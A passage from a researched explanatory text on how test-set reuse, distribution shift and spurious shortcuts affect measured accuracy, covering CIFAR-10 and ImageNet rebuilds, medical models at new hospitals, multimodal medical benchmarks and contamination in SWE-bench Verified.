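Recht and colleagues followed the original data-collection procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate students on the team labelled them. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same years as the originals. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to look at grids of 48 candidates and select those that showed a given class. They compared the final set of 10,000 photographs with ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers had used as their test set.

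| Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
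| ImageNet: Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Every model lost accuracy, including the two that predate convolutional networks (random features and Fisher vectors). The best ImageNet model had the right label among its top five predictions for 90% of the new images, down from 96% on the original test set, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

The ranking of the models hardly changed, however, and there were no diminishing returns. Each additional point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that test-set reuse was probably not the main cause. They did not rule it out, because reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Checking for that would require an unused test set from exactly the old distribution, and nobody had kept one for either dataset.

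### Photographs that fewer people select

The leading explanation was then the distribution of the images, which Recht and colleagues could change deliberately. At least ten workers had judged each ImageNet candidate image, so every photograph had a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it for its class. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled images from all of them.

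| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies in the old set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with 0.7 or more | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A detail of data cleaning changed accuracy by 14 points across the three sets. The best and worst convolutional networks since AlexNet differ by about as much on the old test set.

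Matching by selection frequency is imperfect because a frequency based on about ten workers is a noisy estimate. Suppose workers select clear photographs 90% of the time and doubtful ones 50% of the time, and that three quarters of the old test set is clear but only a quarter of the new candidates are. Among photographs that exactly seven out of ten workers selected, about 60% of the old ones would be clear, compared with 14% of the new ones. The new set would then be harder than the old one even though their measured selection frequencies matched. Logan Engstrom and colleagues raised this problem in 2020 and estimated that it accounted for most of the ImageNet drop. If they are right, the cause is still a change of distribution, but the change was larger than Recht and colleagues intended and the models are less fragile than the drop suggests.

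Models could do worse on harder photographs without having learned the wrong rule. But in a small experiment on the CIFAR-10 images that models most often got wrong, people were about as accurate on the new images as on the old ones. A better rule was therefore available, at least for those images. Recht and colleagues suggest that object size, photographic filters or unusual poses might have made the new images harder for the models, but their study design couldn't determine which.

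### A hundred Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions, uses a secret second test set, which CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lacked. Teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on the first set on a public leaderboard, but the organisers use the second set for the final ranking. When both sets come from the same distribution, the distribution part of the formula is zero, so a systematic difference between the two scores must come from reuse of the first set.

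In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues analysed about a hundred of these competitions and, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public test sets. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the public leaderboard was also a remarkably good guide to the final ranking, although thousands of teams can enter a single competition.

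These results are surprising because reusing held-out data can in principle do great harm, as in the example of the majority vote among random rules. In a simulation by Dwork and colleagues, using a held-out set to choose variables led to overfitting that cross-validation would not have prevented.

Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for why this rarely happens in practice, and the evidence doesn't favour either. One is that researchers may restrict themselves by building only on clear improvements. This would work like the Ladder, an algorithm by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt that protects a leaderboard by restricting the feedback competitors get. The other is that the models people test are much alike. They are trained with similar methods on the same data, and the convolutional networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10.

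Tuning can still go too far in individual projects. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for cases where continued tuning on a validation score led to settings that did worse on a separate test set. About 40% of tuning runs showed this effect. The paper also cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reusing the same data is harder when there are many classes, which would help protect ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes.

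### Models on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the model with the best i.i.d. score is usually a good choice for data from other distributions too. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large convolutional networks, and tested each one on fresh data from its training distribution (i.i.d.) and on data from another distribution (OOD). When they plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its i.i.d. accuracy, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

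| Training data | New data | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the set by Recht and colleagues | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the set by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
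| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training length or amount of training data mostly moved it along the line, and few of these changes lifted a model above it.

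Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on probit-scaled axes, which convert an accuracy into Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. Going from 97.7% to 99.9% therefore covers about the same distance on the axis as going from 50% to 84.1%.

Recht and colleagues give a simple model in which this scale produces a line. Every image has a difficulty τ, and every classifier has a skill *s* and gets the image right with probability Φ(*s* − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on the whole set is

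$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy is then a linear function of skill for any such test set, so accuracies on two such sets are linearly related. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on this scale.

The scores from the rebuilt test sets fit this description closely. On the probit scale, the four CIFAR-10 models in the table above fall by 0.44 to 0.47, and the four ImageNet models by 0.31 to 0.36. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points and the random features lost 12.5, but their probit shifts are nearly the same. The best model lost fewer points because the same shift changes accuracy less when accuracy is close to 100%. So its smaller drop isn't good evidence that better models are more robust. The conclusion about test set reuse still holds, since overfitting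 to the test set should have made the shift clearly larger for later models.

The line is a serious objection to the idea that i.i.d. scores mislead, because a developer who picks the model with the highest i.i.d. score will usually also get the best one for the new satellite images. But the developer can't predict the model's accuracy on those images from the i.i.d. score alone, because finding the line's slope and height requires labelled examples of the new data.

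Even when a line fits many models well, models with equal i.i.d. scores can differ on the new data. With an *R*² of 0.99, the typical distance from the line is a tenth of the spread among all the models. If that spread is 0.5 on the probit scale, models near 50% accuracy are typically about two percentage points off the line. D'Amour and colleagues found differences of about this size between seeds on pixelated images.

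### Where the line breaks down

On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relationship between i.i.d. and OOD accuracy. The training images come from some hospitals and the OOD images from another, which stains and images tissue differently. Models with 95% i.i.d. accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

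Random noise also weakened the correlation. When Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images independently at every pixel, *R*² was only 0.44. It was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

They had predicted this difference from a mathematical model with two labels, in which inputs form one bell-shaped cloud around a point **μ** and another around −**μ**, each with standard deviation σ. The new distribution shrinks **μ** by a factor α, moves it a distance β in a random direction, and multiplies σ by γ. For any linear classifier in *d* dimensions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

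$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as *d* grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the classifier's direction. Only the general weakening of the signal remains, and it affects all classifiers in proportion. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a direction that severely harms some of them but not others. Reversing a spurious cue has a similar effect, because the shift then lies along a feature that only some models use.

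Pretraining on other data can also move models off the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line on the wildlife photographs, but not on the satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which would help with new camera positions but not with pictures all taken from directly above.

They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without training them on any CIFAR-10 images. These networks still lost accuracy between the old and new test sets, but less than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. Part of the drop that Recht and colleagues measured therefore seems to come from patterns that are useful only in CIFAR-10, and part from the new images being harder.

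### When better i.i.d. scores mean worse OOD scores

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies had missed inverse correlations between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance because the models they compared were too similar.

They started with ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their pretraining seed. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer with ten seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. This produced 1,000 classifiers. Among those from the same pretrained network, more training usually raised i.i.d. accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. They then used their method for forcing models to differ, which produced 24 classifiers per run instead of one. In this larger collection, OOD accuracy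 first rose with i.i.d. accuracy and then clearly fell.

The falling trends disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes over the data and put all ten pretrained networks in the same plot. The points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal i.i.d. scores and widely varying OOD scores. A large study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues had reported this same pattern and no trade-offs.

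Ordinary classifiers do show the falling trend on Camelyon17, but it is modest. Their i.i.d. scores cover a narrow range, and the trend is clearer for some pretrained networks than for others. Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations to some extent on four of five further datasets without using the method that forces models to differ. One of the clearest was on Waterbirds, where it could be expected because researchers had planted the spurious cue. Another was on a dataset of research papers from different years, which had no planted cue. On both datasets, stopping training at the best i.i.d. score would have missed a model with a better OOD score. Such results are expected under structural conflict, and one such dataset is enough to show that OOD scores do not always rise with i.i.d. scores.

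### Benchmarks that leave the spurious cue in place

The rising line could also reflect the choice of test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a test set cannot reveal reliance on a spurious feature if the feature still predicts the label in that set. Stanford HAI's article on their work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which labels any animal on green grass a cow. Photographs of cows in another country's meadows would be OOD data, but the model would still do well on them.

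In the papaya example, the softness rule overtakes the crate rule only at stalls where crate colour has become the less reliable cue. In the conflict case, the crate rule scores 95% at the first stall and the softness rule 90%. At a new stall with poorer light and a less careful seller, crate colour might be right 90% of the time and softness 85%. Both rules lose five points, so the crate rule stays ahead. With more models of this kind, the plot would show a rising line even though the best ones depended on crates.

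Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and prove that the rising line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still showed the line, and they conclude that these are misspecified as tests of robustness to spurious features. This would also help to explain why ordinary training has done so well on DomainBed. *Spawrious* (2023) had already made a similar point about the satellite images, where the test photographs are several years newer than the training photographs but don't reverse their correlations.

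ColoredMNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour agrees with the label to a known degree. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), standard methods kept their high accuracy on data in which colour was correlated with the label as in training, but did badly where the correlation was reversed. Adding a second source with a reversed correlation to the training data removed most of the difference in accuracy.

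The argument about misspecified benchmarks doesn't establish how often harmful shifts occur. The satellite and wildlife datasets come from practical applications, and nobody designed them to be easy. If spurious cues usually survive such changes, a user who faces only changes of that kind can rely on the line, even though it doesn't show which features the models use. But a test set collected in a few places covers only the shifts that happened there, so it is weak evidence that the cues usually survive. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that earlier work on the NICO++ benchmark measured the shifts in older datasets and found that their range was narrow.

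### Falling lines inside a rising one

Even when OOD accuracy rises with i.i.d. accuracy across a whole test set, the set can contain examples on which models with higher i.i.d. accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each OOD test set for a subset with the lowest possible correlation between i.i.d. and OOD accuracy. They used one group of models to choose the subset and a different group to measure the correlation on it.

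| OOD test set | Examples | Largest subset with a falling line |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Wildlife photographs from a new place | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 |

The correlation was 0.86 across all the X-rays but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000, so the positive correlation for the whole test set must come from the other 23% of images. For the wildlife photographs, the subset included animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the images left out were more like the training data.

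Several checks suggest that a search through thousands of examples would not find a negative correlation in just any dataset. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation. The X-ray result also held, though less strongly, when the search and the test used models from different architecture families. In the sketches, the search found only a small subset with a negative correlation.

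A difference in labelling could also produce a falling line, even if the better models don't rely on a spurious feature. If the new hospital system labels some borderline X-rays differently, a model that has learned the first system's standard more precisely will disagree with those labels more often. The comparison with the most misclassified examples makes general difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out a systematic difference in labelling.

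Average accuracy hides such subsets because it gives common conditions more weight than rare ones. Suppose a buyer tests the two papaya rules at twenty new stalls. Softness is right 90% of the time at every stall. Crate colour is right 95% of the time at eighteen stalls and half the time at the other two. Crate colour has the higher average, 90.5%, so a buyer who goes by the average will choose it and misjudge half the fruit at two stalls.

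### Models trained on the web

All these comparisons assume that we know which data a model has not seen. Drawings are clearly OOD for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs. But CLIP and similar models learn from web images that include drawings, cartoons and paintings as well as photographs, so a test on drawings may effectively be an i.i.d. test for them.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) filtered LAION, a huge public collection of web images with captions, into one set of natural photographs and one of renditions such as drawings, with neither containing the other style. They trained CLIP models on these sets and tested them on standard OOD collections in the style missing from training. A significant part of CLIP's usual performance depended on training examples in the same style as the test. They conclude that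 the difficulties of the ImageNet era remain, and that web-scale training gives only the "illusion" of OOD generalisation.

This problem is broader than contamination in the strict sense, where the training data include the test images or close copies of them. A model could have been trained on none of the test images and still have learned from millions of drawings. That is fine for someone who wants software that recognises drawings, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues also looked for the mixture of photographs and renditions that works best for both. But a developer would be wrong to take the score on drawings as evidence that the model will work on images in a style that is rare on the web.

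The same uncertainty affects the search for hidden subsets. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without further training, the falling lines disappeared and the correlations were between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against treating this as robustness, because it is unclear whether the examples were new to the models. The models had not been trained specifically on either the i.i.d. or the OOD examples, so both might count as new, but the datasets are public and might have been in the training data.

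A web-trained model that recognises a sketch of a cat may have learned the shape of cats from photographs, or it may have learned from other sketches of cats. Its accuracy on a newly collected set of sketches can be the same in either case, since this accuracy estimates only how often the model errs on similar sketches. To find out what the model relies on, researchers would have to control its training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, or change one cue in the sketches while keeping the rest fixed.

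## Medical models tested in new hospitals

Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and record-keeping, so medical researchers often test a model at a site that supplied none of its training data. This is called external validation, a form of OOD test. An internal test uses held-out patients from the training site and is close to an i.i.d. test.

Most of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so it does not depend on the cut-off a hospital uses to decide who has the disease.

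### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems with very different pneumonia rates.

| Hospital system | Chest X-rays | With pneumonia | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
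| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

The researchers trained a standard image network on data from Mount Sinai, the NIH or both, and kept all the Indiana images for external testing. The table shows the AUC for each combination.

| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
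| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both had by far the best internal score, 0.931, but it was no better within either hospital than the network trained there alone. Its advantage came from comparing patients across hospitals. In the training hospitals, 91.5% of the patients' X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 79.9% of those without it came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of those two shares:

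$$\frac{0.915 + 0.799}{2} \approx 0.857$$

Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried such a rule on the test set.

To use this rule, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right differed between sites, but covering them would not have hidden the hospital. In a sample of NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

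To test whether the pneumonia network used the hospital's identity, Zech and colleagues varied how useful that information was. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate: Mount Sinai, NIH | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
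| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1%, 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1%, 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia, while the Indiana score fell. The rise is strong evidence that the model used a shortcut, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

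In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals also had the highest score at Indiana, and the clearest effect of the shortcut was to inflate the internal score. The AUCs within the two hospitals were 0.733 and 0.805, so a buyer who had asked for them would not have been surprised by 0.815 at Indiana.

Zech and colleagues computed every score on held-out images, and they stress that the problem differs from overfitting in the traditional sense. The problem is built into the pooled data because, before anyone looks at the lungs, the odds of pneumonia are about 43 times as high for a Mount Sinai image as for an NIH image. The best possible rule for that data must therefore use the hospital.

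Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department in every test image, because the two used scanners from different manufacturers. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### Ink around a mole

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) shows more directly that a network responds to a spurious feature, in this case surgical ink. Winkler and colleagues tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it, and also cropped the inked photographs to show only the lesion.

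| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Benign moles wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

This experiment didn't involve a new hospital. The ordinary test used photographs of lesions without ink, and the stress test used the same lesions with ink, so different patients, diagnoses or cameras can't explain the 41 extra false alarms. Cropping removed the surrounding skin as well as the ink, which may be why the cropped photographs gave better results than the uncropped photographs without ink.

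The same figures show why ink could help in a clinic where doctors mark only lesions they suspect are melanomas. If they marked all 23 melanomas and none of the moles, the network would detect every melanoma and wrongly flag 17 moles, slightly better than without any ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images. That could have created the structural conflict that D'Amour and colleagues described.

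### COVID-19 images from two sources

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Many had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar dataset from 408 positive images, taken from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did very well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports a similar drop, from an AUC of 0.96 on images from the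 training source to 0.63 on images from an unseen source.

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether differences in labelling could explain the drop. Images in scientific papers usually show signs of disease, but the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have clear lungs. They therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, as it did when they used simpler models.

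The markers for left and right looked different in the two collections, so the researchers then swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. The researchers repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image also raised the predicted odds.

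Not every COVID-19 network failed in this way. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 for later patients at the training site and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three external datasets. The internal AUC is much lower than 0.96, but it was a far better guide to performance elsewhere. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast helped to separate positive images from negative ones in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in data from the three sources used for those external tests.

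### Why a score changes at a new hospital

A model can score lower at a new hospital for at least three reasons: a shortcut it relied on no longer works, the mix of patients is different, or the labels or equipment are different.

A change in disease rates alone can make a network look worse. Suppose a network detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of patients without pneumonia at every hospital. 82% of the network's alarms would be correct at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate, but only 8% at Indiana's. The AUC would stay the same in this example, but it could fall at a hospital with milder cases that are harder to see.

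Labels can also change a score when the network is equally good everywhere. If a network is right about 90% of patients, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

At a hospital with perfect labels, the measured accuracy would be 90%.

A model's performance can rise or fall at a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images, whose labels came from software that read radiologists' reports. They tested the networks on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, using labels agreed by several radiologists. One network's average AUC fell from 0.857 on NIH images to 0.824 at Stanford, across the eight findings the datasets shared. Across the ten findings that could be compared in Hanoi, it rose from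 0.829 to 0.893. Chapagai and colleagues say the rise is consistent with cleaner labels, but the patients and images also differed, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

The cut-offs for reporting a finding transferred much less well than the rankings. With the cut-off chosen at the NIH, the same network detected 42.4% of oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases there but only 0.8% at Stanford, or one case in 121. Its AUC for oedema at Stanford was still above 0.82, so it usually ranked patients with oedema above those without it. A hospital could correct much of this failure by choosing a new cut-off from its own labelled images, but that would not help if the network had ranked patients by a clue that did not work at that hospital.

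Researchers can separate the causes by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a pneumonia network to ignore whether the X-ray beam had entered through the patient's front or back. It did better at other hospitals than a standard network, so relying on this clue probably caused part of the standard network's drop in performance there.

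| Study | What the researchers changed | What they could test |
|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | Pneumonia rates at the training hospitals | Use of the hospital's identity |
| Winkler and colleagues | Ink on the same lesions | Use of ink |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Labels of the external images | Effect of different labelling |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Markers in the same images | Use of markers |
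| Janizek and colleagues | Whether training discouraged use of the view | Use of the view |
| Chapagai and colleagues | The whole hospital | Total change, but not its cause |

None of these studies measures how much each of the three causes contributed to a given drop in performance. Researchers could do this by imaging the same patients on both hospitals' machines, having the same radiologists label all the images, and comparing patients with equally severe disease.

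Heat maps that highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction are weaker evidence. DeGrave and colleagues used them to find possible shortcuts, then checked those by editing images. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps could reveal individual mistakes. On a set of Stanford findings, the brightest point fell in the right area at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. An error detector based on the network's confidence gained at most 0.011 in AUC when it also used a measure of how closely the map focused on the chest. For one network, the relation between this measure and correct answers reversed between hospitals.

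### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

External validation misses any shortcut that still works at the new hospital, a weakness that Salaudeen and colleagues also found in OOD benchmarks. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well at new sites as at the training site, so either could be such a shortcut if it is related to COVID-19 at both.

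Medical treatment creates shortcuts of this kind. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray often means that somebody has already made the diagnosis. For one network, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on those without. Patients with drains may differ in other ways, so the drains may not account for the whole difference. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so an ordinary external test would include them, but new patients arriving at an emergency department with a collapsed lung would not have one yet.

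Hospital records contain similar clues. The developer of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. A later external validation, covering 38,455 hospital stays, found an AUC of 0.63. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites this comparison and warns that a model's overall score may depend on records of how clinicians have already responded to a patient. For example, a model that uses a doctor's order for sepsis tests as a clue may do well at every hospital but give little help before a doctor suspects sepsis. To check for this, researchers have to score the model's predictions from that earlier period separately.

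### Multimodal models and medical questions

Recent stress tests also cover multimodal models, which accept both text and images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have since been superseded. The multiple-choice questions come from two collections named after the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*, and pair a short case description with one or more images. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy.

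| Questions | Original | Changed input |
|---|---|---|
| All *NEJM* questions | 80.9% | 67.6% without images |
| All *JAMA* questions | 86.6% | 82.9% without images |
| 175 *NEJM* questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% without images |
| 40 *NEJM* questions tied to visual features | 83.3% | 51.7% with an image that fits another answer |

The text of some questions may be enough to answer them, so high accuracy without images isn't necessarily a fault. Gu and colleagues therefore had clinicians choose 175 questions that nobody should be able to answer from the text. Guessing would score 20% on these, and GPT-5 scored 37.7%. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with unrelated ones, its score without images fell to 20%, so it must have been using some association with the original options. The association could have come from contamination, because many of the questions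 are online, or from patterns in how examiners choose wrong answers.

The tests also show that GPT-5 used the images. With images present, replacing the wrong options raised its accuracy to 90.9%. In the last row of the table, the correct answer changed with the image, and GPT-5 gave the new answer about half the time. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the substituted images may have been harder to interpret. They found that newer models did modestly better than older ones on these stricter tests. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer, which may be the best response when the image is missing.

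These tests show that a benchmark score can overstate how well a model reads images, but they don't measure its performance in a hospital.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked a language model with 8 billion parameters whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They then changed only the word giving the patient's gender, leaving the medical evidence the same. The model's answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and changed most often for hypertension. Differences between hospitals can't explain this result, because each comparison uses the same patient's notes. The model is small, so the rates may not apply to the largest current systems.

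### How typical the failures are

Most published external tests show some loss of performance, but usually less than in the best-known cases. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 deep learning algorithms did worse on external data, and 24% did substantially worse. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies, found that 27 had tested a model at an outside centre. The median drop in accuracy was 6.4 percentage points, and the middle half of the drops ranged from 3.1 to 11.8 points.

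These figures include only tests that somebody chose to run and publish. Striking failures are probably easier to publish than routine checks that found no change, which would make failures look more common than they are. But developers have little reason to publish poor external results for their own products, which would make failures look rarer. The case studies are even less representative. DeGrave and colleagues deliberately copied a way of collecting data that made shortcuts almost unavoidable, so their result shows how badly such a network can fail, but not what share of medical models would do so.

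## Language models and agents

Researchers could test the pneumonia networks at a hospital that had supplied none of the training images. Large language models can rarely be tested on data so clearly separate from their training data, because they are trained on much of the public web. Developers pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in that text. They then train it further on selected examples and on tasks that a program can score.

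The guarantee for a held-out test fails if the training data contain the test questions, and this contamination is hard to rule out when the questions are public. Nobody can state the distribution of the training text, so it is often unclear whether new questions are an i.i.d. or an OOD test, as with CLIP and drawings.

Suppose a model gets 60% of unfamiliar questions right, but has seen a quarter of a public test and always answers those questions correctly. Its score will be

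$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.70$$

Contamination has added ten percentage points.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code as it was before the fix. Its solution counts as correct if the repaired program passes hidden tests. The projects and the original human-written fixes are public.

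In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project in question, might have added this parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2. Django's release notes contain that information, so the model may have learned it without seeing the test.

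OpenAI then searched for contamination by having one model question others. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the hidden tests and the human-written fix. It had 15 turns to get details of the problem out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information the replies contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

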